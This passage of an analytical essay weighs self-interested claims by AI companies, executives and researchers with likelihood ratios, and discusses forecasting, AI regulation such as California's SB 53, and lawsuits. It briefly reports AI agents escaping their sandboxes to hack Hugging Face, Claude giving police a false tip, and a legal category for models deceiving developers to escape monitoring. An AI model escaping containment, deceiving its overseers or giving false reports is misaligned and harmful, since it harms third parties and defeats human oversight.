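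This rule excludes people who might profit from frightening claims about AI, but it also excludes some of those who know the models best. It can't remove every interest either, since mathematicians may want to slow a technology that threatens their profession. Mathematicians have also seen AI's mathematical ability grow firsthand, but they have less expertise on the danger to humanity.

### Apple's puzzles

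A negative claim about AI can also be self-serving. In June 2025 Apple was behind its rivals in AI and had recently postponed a promised improvement to Siri. That month Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that other companies' reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. If customers believed that these models had hit a basic limit, Apple's delay would look less serious.

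One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. Giving the models an explicit procedure for solving a puzzle did not help. Near the point of failure, the models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

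A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each move took 8 tokens, an answer would have room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The token limit can't directly explain why models failed well below it, but the paper suggests that they could somehow anticipate running out of room. Letting models answer with a short program that generates the moves, instead of the full list, would help show whether they failed at reasoning or at writing out so many moves.

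The reply's other objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people, so a model's failure to move them is not evidence of weakness.

The reply's human writer credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Anthropic sold one of the models that Apple had criticized, so this looks like a worse conflict of interest than Apple's. The conflict doesn't affect the reply's objection to the river puzzle, because anyone can verify that six pairs can't cross. Apple's motive justified examining the experiment closely, but the flaws were in the puzzles. The experiment did identify tasks that 2025 models handled badly. The wider suggestion of a basic limit on reasoning has become less plausible, given the theorems that models have since proved.

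### An insider who risked his equity

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. He expected the refusal to cost him his equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' vested equity. He therefore lost much less than he had risked, but whether he acted against his interest depends on what he expected when he refused.

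Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence of sincerity because it satisfies Spence's condition. The equity was worth the same to him whatever he believed, but the freedom to criticize OpenAI was worth much more if he had serious criticisms. Someone without them would have had little reason to give up a fortune for that freedom. Kokotajlo became well known afterwards, but he could hardly have counted on fame to make up for the loss.

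Even sincere people can be mistaken, so his sacrifice doesn't establish that his worries were correct. Readers also hear about the rare employee who makes a sacrifice and not about the hundreds who don't. Suppose a company has 500 employees, and each has a 2% chance of being alarmed enough to give up a fortune if its technology is dangerous, but only a 0.5% chance if it isn't. If the technology is safe, there is still a 92% chance that at least one employee will do so. If it is dangerous, the chance is almost 100%. The news that somebody has made the sacrifice therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The number of employees who do so is more informative, since the expected number is 10 if the technology is dangerous and 2 or 3 if it isn't.

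The silence of the other employees is weak evidence too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI limited what Kokotajlo could say publicly about the future while he worked there, and he never published the promised sequel to his earlier forecasts. Agreements like the one he refused can also keep employees quiet after they leave, whether or not there is something to worry about.

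Kokotajlo's forecasting record is better evidence of his accuracy than his sacrifice is. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he described how AI might develop up to 2026. Four years later, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the forecast read like a "basically reasonable history". Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and so had a reason to praise Kokotajlo, its lead author, but readers can compare the old forecast with events for themselves.

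### If anyone can have a motive

A serious objection to weighing claims by interest is that a determined reader can find a motive for any claim after seeing it, and so discount whatever they dislike. METR's slowdown result seems to go against its interest if METR wants to alarm people, but to serve its interest if METR wants a reputation for independence. Epoch AI's mixed review of Mythos could please or annoy Anthropic, depending on which half a reader quotes.

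It can be hard to tell which way a person's interests would bias them, as with Tim Gowers, who vouched for OpenAI's unit distance proof. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) disclosed that he had contacts at OpenAI and early, free access to its models, though it had never paid him. Readers might therefore think him biased in favor of AI. But he also leads a Cambridge group that studies how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it. Language models succeeded without the group's insights and removed one of its main reasons to exist, which Gowers considers more of a reason to be against AI. He hoped, "perhaps naive[ly]", that readers would not dismiss his argument because of who he was.

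The objection is largely right for someone like Gowers. He has interests on both sides and nobody can measure them, so it is better to treat him as an ordinary expert and consider his reasons. Outsiders can more easily assess Kokotajlo's equity and a bank's underwriting fees, because they can learn roughly how much money was at stake and when.

Readers can also avoid inventing a motive to fit a result by writing down what a source would like to find before looking at what it found. METR, for example, had published its concern about fast AI progress well before it found that AI slowed programmers down. Readers can then imagine the opposite finding. Suppose a reader attributes the slowdown result to METR's desire for attention, but would have attributed a speedup to its desire to cause alarm. That accusation does not depend on the evidence and should not change anyone's mind.

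Some motives also encourage people to tell the truth, such as the wish to relieve guilt by confessing. An evaluator that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to report any slowdown it finds and not to invent one.

When a source's motive is uncertain, a reader can average over the possibilities. Suppose a group that wanted to find a slowdown would report one with probability 0.9 if it was real and 0.4 if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. For a group that disliked the result, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.05, a ratio of 14. A reader who thinks both motives equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives 0.8 / 0.225, or about 3.6. This is much closer to 2.25 than to 14, because a group that wanted the result would produce most of the false reports. Doubt about a source's motives therefore removes most of the extra weight that a statement against interest would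 otherwise have, but the report still counts as evidence.

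## Using interested claims in forecasts

Forecasters often have to use a company's claims about questions that nobody outside the company can answer. They need a probability, so it isn't enough to decide whether the company seems trustworthy. The following procedure produces one:

1. Write down exactly what the source claimed, and beside it the question the forecast has to answer. The two often differ.
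2. List who would hear the claim, and what the source stood to gain or lose with each audience on the day it spoke.
3. Split a mixed statement into its damaging, neutral and self-serving parts, and judge each part separately.
4. Estimate how often this source would make the claim if it were true, and how often if it were false.
5. Limit the ratio for honest error. A source that judges such questions correctly 85% of the time can't supply a ratio above 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, even if it is completely sincere.
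6. Trace repeated claims to their origin, and count each origin once.
7. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source's word. If it settles the question, the source's motives no longer matter.
8. Record the probability, the ratios and what would settle the question, then score the forecast once the answer is known.

Estimating how often a source would make a false claim is the hardest part. The best guide is a set of similar claims that outsiders later checked, such as the scores on benchmarks that Epoch AI reran. Without such a record, the estimate is a guess, so it makes sense to try several values.

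### Has AI sped up Google's research?

Suppose a forecaster in early December 2026 wants to know whether AI has substantially sped up research at Google DeepMind. The forecaster defines "substantially" to mean that, in October and November, the lab's research as a whole moved at least 1.5 times as fast as it would have with the same people and computers but no AI.

She starts at 40%. Participants in METR's May survey typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which is around the threshold. But programmers have overestimated such gains before, and programming is only part of research. Someone else could reasonably start at 20% or 60%.

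Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but Kavukcuoglu later called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's gains. Both claims could be true. The report also found that some components of the research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". If AI made research 1.2 times as fast, Kavukcuoglu might call that a major factor while the report might call it insignificant. In that case, the answer to the forecaster's question would be no. His remark therefore bears on her question less directly than the October finding does.

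The incentives also differed. The October finding reassured regulators and may have disappointed investors. Kavukcuoglu spoke to the Financial Times, which many investors read, three months after SemiAnalysis had written off his lab, according to Sina Tech.

His statement was also mixed. He credited self-improvement but conceded that the process still needs people, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports his promise that people would keep oversight of it. That promise would please regulators but has no bearing on how fast research went in the autumn. His concession is credible, but research could still be 1.5 times as fast with people involved. So only the credit he gave to self-improvement needs a ratio here.

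The News International and Sina Tech covered the same remarks, so the three articles together deserve only one ratio.

Outside tests can confirm that a company's models improved, but they are of limited help in explaining why. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on its index of model intelligence, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class. That is a large improvement, but more computing power or better organization could have produced it, and Google itself credited those.

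The forecaster now has to choose some probabilities. She assumes that Google would correctly judge 85% of the time whether its research had sped up this much. The first four rows of the table are her judgements about what Google would then say, and nobody has measured any of them. The columns run from low likelihood ratios to high ones:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google denies a speed-up when it believes there was none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
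| Google denies a speed-up when it believes there was one | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Its chief credits AI when Google believes there was a speed-up | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Its chief credits AI when Google believes there was none | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Denial's ratio, against a speed-up | 1.22 | 2.45 | 5.67 |
| Chief's remark's ratio, for a speed-up | 1.10 | 1.39 | 2.45 |
| Posterior if the claims are independent | 37% | 27% | 22% |
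| Posterior if both depend on one belief | 37% | 26% | 11% |

In the middle column, the denial would have a ratio of 4 (0.60 / 0.15) if Google always knew the truth. Allowing for honest error cuts this to 2.45. If the claims are independent, the prior odds of 2 to 3 become 2/3 × 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.38, which is a probability of 27%.

The claims are probably not independent, because Google has one set of internal evidence about its research. The last row assumes that this evidence leads Google to a single belief, which affects both statements. In the high column, Google denies a speed-up only when it believes there was none, so readers can infer its belief from the denial and learn nothing more from its chief's remark. The denial alone lowers the forecaster's probability from 40% to 11%. Multiplying in the remark as well would wrongly raise it to 22%.

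In the middle column, the dependence changes the result by only one point, because neither statement is much evidence of what Google believes. Kavukcuoglu spoke some weeks after the report and may have seen new evidence. If so, the right answer lies between the last two rows.

The columns also omit some combinations. If the claims are independent, a strong denial with a weak remark would give about 11%, and a weak denial with a strong remark about 57%. The prior matters about as much. With the middle ratios and a single belief, a forecaster who started at 20% would end at 12%, and one who started at 60% would end at 45%. A forecaster could reasonably record 26% and note that sensible people's estimates could be well above or below it.

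She could later score the forecast with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better. Her 26% would score 0.07 if the answer was no and 0.55 if it was yes, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. She would learn very little about her judgement from one result, but fifty might show that she tends to trust denials too much.

Someone also has to establish whether the forecast was right. A randomized experiment inside Google, like METR's with programmers, would be good evidence. A forecaster could more easily predict whether Google's next safety report will again find no significant acceleration, but that would test how well she predicts Google's statements rather than its research.

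### Grading sources and information separately

Intelligence officers face a similar problem with informants. British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Under the code, officers give each report a letter for its source's reliability and a number for its information's credibility. For example, a C3 report comes from a fairly reliable source and is possibly true.

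*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) includes the US Army's version of the letters, which run from A, for a source with "a history of complete reliability", to E, for one with a history of invalid information. Officers base the letter on the source's previous reports. A source without any gets an F, which means that there is no basis for a judgement, not that the source is untrustworthy.

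An AI developer would need a separate letter grade for the reliability of each kind of claim it makes. Google might earn a B for benchmark scores, since the score Epoch measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro was within two points of Google's own. It should get an F for claims about how much AI speeds up its research, because outsiders have never been able to check one. A single grade for the whole company would let its good record on benchmark scores lend credibility to very different claims.

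The letter grades also don't reflect what the source stands to gain this time. An informant who has been right about ten minor matters gets an A, even if he now has a strong reason to lie. The opportunists in Sobel's reputation model exploit this weakness.

Officers are supposed to grade the source (with a letter) and the information (with a number) independently, but in practice they mostly give matching grades such as B2 or C3. They may be basing their grade for the information on their opinion of the source. If so, a forecaster who discounted the report for both grades would be counting the same doubt twice.

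The same thing can happen with motive. Suppose the forecaster considers only Kavukcuoglu's remark, and has already lowered its ratio to 1.39 because he had something to sell. Her estimate rises from 40% to 48%. If she then halves the result because Google is biased, she ends at 24%, well below where she started. She has treated the remark as evidence that research did not speed up, which would make sense only if Google were more likely to make such a remark when research had not sped up. People make the opposite mistake with an admission when they give it a high ratio because it goes against the company's interest, then raise their estimate again because the company seems honest.

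*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying intelligence methods to AI companies. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, weapons monitoring and human rights investigation to learn whether outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. The interviewees consistently advised treating AI companies as interested parties. One warned that dramatic stories about AI, including stories of systems "going rogue", may serve a company's commercial purposes. The paper gives the example of a social network marketed as only for AI agents, where people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts.

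They extend the advice to safety reports, which companies may publish partly to look better than their competitors. Such a report can be accurate without being independent. They would treat a report as preliminary until technical evidence from outside the company supports it.

This is sound advice for someone deciding whether to raise an alarm, but a forecaster can't always wait for supporting evidence. Bollinger and colleagues also don't estimate how often companies exaggerate, so a forecaster can't get a likelihood ratio from their advice. They have an interest of their own, since they want funding for an independent monitoring body, which would be more necessary if companies' reports were unreliable. Their basic point that a safety report is still a company's account of itself doesn't depend on that interest.

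### Executives' dates for AGI

An executive's forecast should be treated differently from a claim about a finished model, because the executive doesn't know the answer either. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer" and reports that earlier in the year he had said three to five years. That article and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) both take the new forecast from one Wall Street Journal magazine profile, so they count as one claim.

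The revision is smaller than it sounds, because part of it is just the passing of time. If Hassabis gave the earlier forecast in January, it meant between January 2029 and January 2031. The new one means October 2028 to October 2029, so the early end is three months earlier and the late end fifteen months earlier. These shifts are uncertain, because Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different versions of Hassabis's earlier forecasts.

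A change in a person's forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. The date an executive gives for AGI depends partly on his temperament, how he defines it and what his company sells. These usually stay the same between interviews, so their effects largely cancel out when we compare his forecasts. Suppose he always names a date two years earlier than he expects. If he says 2032 and later says 2029, both dates are misleading, but the date he expects has still moved three years earlier.

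The direction of the change matters as well. A shorter forecast suits Google, whose investors are paying for a great deal of computing. Suppose an executive would announce a shorter forecast with probability 0.5 if the evidence had become more encouraging, and 0.3 if it hadn't. The announcement's likelihood ratio is about 1.7. Suppose the same executive would announce a longer forecast with probability 0.2 if the evidence had become more discouraging, and 0.01 otherwise. That announcement's likelihood ratio is 20. If Hassabis had moved his date later, as Kokotajlo did in 2025, forecasters should have given the change much more weight.

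A forecast of short timelines could also hurt Google by encouraging regulation. Hassabis argued in the same profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", so he was at least thinking about regulators. This is a small reason to take his forecast more seriously than one aimed only at investors.

On 25 November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In October 2023 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of AGI by 2028 was about 50%.

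The increase from 50% to 65% understates how far Legg has moved, because three years have passed without AGI. Anyone who repeats the same probability as a deadline approaches has become more optimistic. If Legg had spread his 50% evenly over four years in 2023, each year would have had 12.5 points. Three years without AGI would have ruled out 37.5 points, leaving a chance of 12.5 / 62.5, or 20%, for the last year. Going from 20% to 65% requires a likelihood ratio of about 7. The ratio would be smaller if Legg thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the later years than the earlier ones, as he probably did.

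Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg's minimal version can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, while Hassabis requires the full range of human abilities. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also work for the same company and can see the same unreleased models, so their optimism should count for only a little more than one person's.

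Nobody can check either forecast yet, but there are ways to judge them. One is to look for what should happen first if they are right. According to 24matins, DeepMind still has several technical limitations to overcome. If Hassabis is right about 2028, DeepMind should be overcoming most of them during 2027, and he could be asked now to name the results he expects by then. Another way is to look at similar forecasts that come due sooner. Kanchwala mentions that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, so his earliest date is January 2027. A company's spending can show that its executives believe their forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right.

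### When the boasts come true

Executives' past forecasts seem to have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose deadlines had passed by September, and only one came true. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. But with only five predictions, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which may be less accurate than most, and counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

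In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

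Todd had a reason to like this result, because critics had accused him of believing chief executives' hype in his March 2025 article. But he compared dated forecasts with published figures, and he included his mistakes. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

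The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI companies, had predicted this sort of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who ignored Schmidt because of his investments would have missed one of the few accurate forecasts.

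A developer's motive to exaggerate is a reason to bring the likelihood ratio of its boasts closer to 1, but not a reason to keep an outdated prior. Suppose a developer announces that its next model will have some new ability, and a forecaster gives the boast a ratio of 1.5. A forecaster who relies on the slower progress of a few years ago might start at 20% and end at 27%. One who has noticed the recent pace might start at 60% and end at 69%. Both discounted the boast by the same amount, so their forecasts differ only because their priors did.

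Todd's rule would turn Hassabis's estimate of two to three years into a range of two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. This applies the rule well beyond the evidence behind it, which consists of near-term predictions made during 18 months of unusually fast progress. The rule also works better for predictions about model capabilities than for predictions about economic effects. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

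## Using interested claims in regulation

Unlike a forecaster, a regulator usually can't discount a company's claim without affecting what the company says next, because companies watch how it treats the ones that speak up. If a developer admits that its model deletes files and gets a large fine, other developers will learn to keep such faults quiet, but if the regulator just thanks the developer and closes the case, they will learn that admitting a fault has few consequences.

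In July 2026, AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta then demanded more information as OpenAI revealed further incidents. He sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

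Bonta's complaint was about OpenAI's safeguards, not its candor, and Hugging Face might have revealed the attack anyway. But a developer that discovers an incident nobody else knows about could reasonably conclude that staying silent is safer.

### Penalties, leniency and candor

Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 models delete files, and that developers currently admit this with the probabilities used earlier, 0.3 if the fault is real and 0.03 if it isn't. The regulator could punish admissions heavily or treat them leniently:

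| Treatment of admissions | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | True admissions | False admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 900 | 210 |
| Heavy penalties | 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 | 300 | 14 |
| Leniency | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2,400 | 2,100 |

Under heavy penalties, an admission is about 96% likely to be true, but the regulator never hears about 2,700 of the 3,000 faults. Under leniency, it hears about most of them, but an admission is only 53% likely to be true. A regulator that can easily check admissions should prefer leniency, because checking removes false admissions but doesn't reveal faults that nobody admitted. Leniency also makes silence more reassuring, since about 11% of the silent developers would have the fault, compared with 28% under heavy penalties.

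Some forms of leniency weaken admissions as evidence more than others. A reduced fine mainly attracts developers with real faults, because the others have no fine to reduce. Cautious developers would still make some false reports, because they would feel safe reporting every odd test result. A government contract for candid companies would weaken admissions more, since it rewards invented faults as well as real ones.

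The regulator can also punish concealment. Suppose a fault costs a developer $5 million in investigations and lost sales once people know about it, and a hidden fault has a 20% chance of coming out. Hiding it costs $1 million on average, so the developer will stay silent. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeds $20 million.

### When a warning is enough

A regulator also has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. If a precaution would prevent the harm completely, a simple rule is to take it when

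probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of precaution

If the precaution costs 1 and the harm costs 20, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. If the precaution prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 10%.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model could disable a hospital's computers. If the developer then warns that it could, and the warning has a modest likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises to 5.8%. That is enough to justify a precaution, even though the warning is probably wrong.

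Now suppose the regulator starts with a 20% probability that another model has the ability, and its developer says the model is harmless. To bring the probability below 5%, the evidence of safety must have a ratio of more than 4.75. A self-serving reassurance with a ratio of 1.3 reduces it only to 16%. As calculated earlier, passing a test reduces it to 11% if the test would detect the ability half the time, and to about 1% if it would detect it 95% of the time. So although the regulator can act on the warning, it should verify the reassurance before relying on it.

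This difference comes from the losses that mistakes cause and does not mean that people who give warnings are more honest. The difference also depends on the precaution. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on might cause a loss of 10 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 50%, far above what the weak warning could support.

One objection is that the rule rewards exaggeration. A safety group could get new rules by describing the worst case, and a large developer could support expensive requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law in August 2026. OpenAI had opposed the same law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. After the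 hack, OpenAI could expect stricter rules anyway and had a reason to help write them, so asking for stricter rules on itself may not have been against its interest.

One reply is that the regulator can adjust for exaggeration. In the hospital example, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to raise the probability from 2% to 5%. If developers would give the same warning about any model, the ratio is 1 and the regulator should ignore the warning, but it would then ignore true warnings too. Another reply is that the regulator can tolerate many false alarms. With these costs, it breaks even if 19 of every 20 warnings are false, although people may stop listening well before false warnings become that common.

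The best response is to test for the danger before taking the full precaution. If an accurate test costs 0.1, running it after the warning and taking the precaution only if it confirms the danger lowers the average cost from 1 to about 0.16. This works only if the test finishes before the harm can happen, so a regulator may sometimes need a temporary restriction during testing.

### What California's law does to candor

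The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, penalizes some false statements about AI. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.

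The ban therefore applies to a false claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon, but not to a false boast about programming. It covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances. It exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, so sincere mistakes will continue.

Only the larger developers face the maximum penalty, which is $1 million per violation. That is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and far below the $20 million needed in the example. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the changes that weakened the bill before it passed, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The harm from a lawsuit to a company's reputation could still be much greater than the fine.

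A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews, where an executive can decline to answer. But larger developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. They must also publish a safety framework that gives the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, and they can be fined for not following it. One of the critics' main complaints in 2025 was about safety reports that lacked clear thresholds.

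SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

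These definitions leave out a lot. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Claude's false murder tip doesn't seem to qualify either. The deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials may redact what companies call trade secrets even when they share the reports with legislators. Confidentiality removes one reason to distrust a warning, because a developer can't impress investors with a report they never see. But it prevents outside experts from noticing errors. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without company names. The summary may show how common incidents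 are, but it won't show which developers are candid.

A developer can't use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and can't punish them for reporting it. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

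However, "covered" means only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors. The provisions also don't protect employees who go to journalists, so they would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticize OpenAI publicly.

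Whistleblower protection makes each report a slightly weaker sign of sincerity, since the employee risks less. But it should lead to more reports, and reports of the same fault from several employees are better evidence than a single report from someone who gave up a fortune to make it.

### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. It also said they could be fined up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report, and up to $3 million for later ones. Higher fines for repeat offenders make sense for companies that publish several safety reports a year, but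 even these fines are small for the largest developers.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to assess severe risks, send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it. Under Article 101 of the Act, a company that answers a regulator's request for information misleadingly can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines was due to begin in August 2026. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, so a false answer would be a serious risk even if the chance of discovery were low.

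The US government relies more on voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer may tell officials about a dangerous ability more frankly if hackers and investors aren't listening. But outsiders don't know which companies took part, so they can't learn anything from a refusal. They also don't know what result would stop a release, so a launch after secret testing is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Developers have to use the few cases they can see, such as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, to guess how the government treats candor.

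### Turning warnings against the people who gave them

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

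Much of the evidence cited against AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs can use such remarks as an opposing party's statements, whether or not they were against the speaker's interest.

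The remarks are good evidence that the executives knew about the danger, even if their estimates were inaccurate. They are weaker evidence of how great the danger is. Altman spoke before OpenAI had a product, and nobody can test Amodei's 25% estimate. The complaint also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but companies have a legal reason to include such warnings even when the risk is remote. The incidents in the complaint are more persuasive than the predictions because several left records on other organizations' computers.

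One of those incidents is Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which appeared in the complaint less than five weeks after Anthropic disclosed it. A company lawyer might well cite this as a reason not to disclose the next embarrassing test result.

Such lawsuits discourage a warning if being quoted in court costs a company more, on average, than the warning is worth to it. Suppose an exaggerated warning brings a developer $5 million in publicity, and a true one brings $8 million because it also brings help with a real problem. If being quoted in court costs $6 million on average, developers will stop exaggerating but still give true warnings. If it costs $9 million, they will stop giving either kind.

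The November case may discourage warnings about AI less than it seems to. Meta is a defendant even though the complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg acknowledging only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". The executives can't take back a decade of warnings, and securities law still penalizes companies that leave important risks out of their filings.

Caution can also attract lawsuits. In September, a case reported in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accused four developers of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Executives may therefore help one group of plaintiffs by calling for a slowdown, or another by describing the danger and continuing development.

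Lawmakers could protect some admissions without protecting the conduct behind them. In American federal courts, a customer who falls on a shop's broken stair can't use the shop's later repair to prove negligence, because otherwise owners might hesitate to fix stairs. A comparable rule could keep an incident report out of a lawsuit if the developer filed it promptly, while still letting plaintiffs prove the incident with server logs and witnesses. The rule would make some valid claims harder to prove, so it should probably not cover developers that report late or leave out important facts.

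### Relying less on motive

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by demanding evidence that is useful whatever the developer's motives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how many times they ran the test. They should also report what result would have indicated a dangerous ability, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

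These details expose problems that a summary can hide. For example, when OpenAI tested o3, it made a published biology benchmark harder and more realistic by changing its questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. Outsiders can interpret the score only if they know exactly what changed. When details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the public report.

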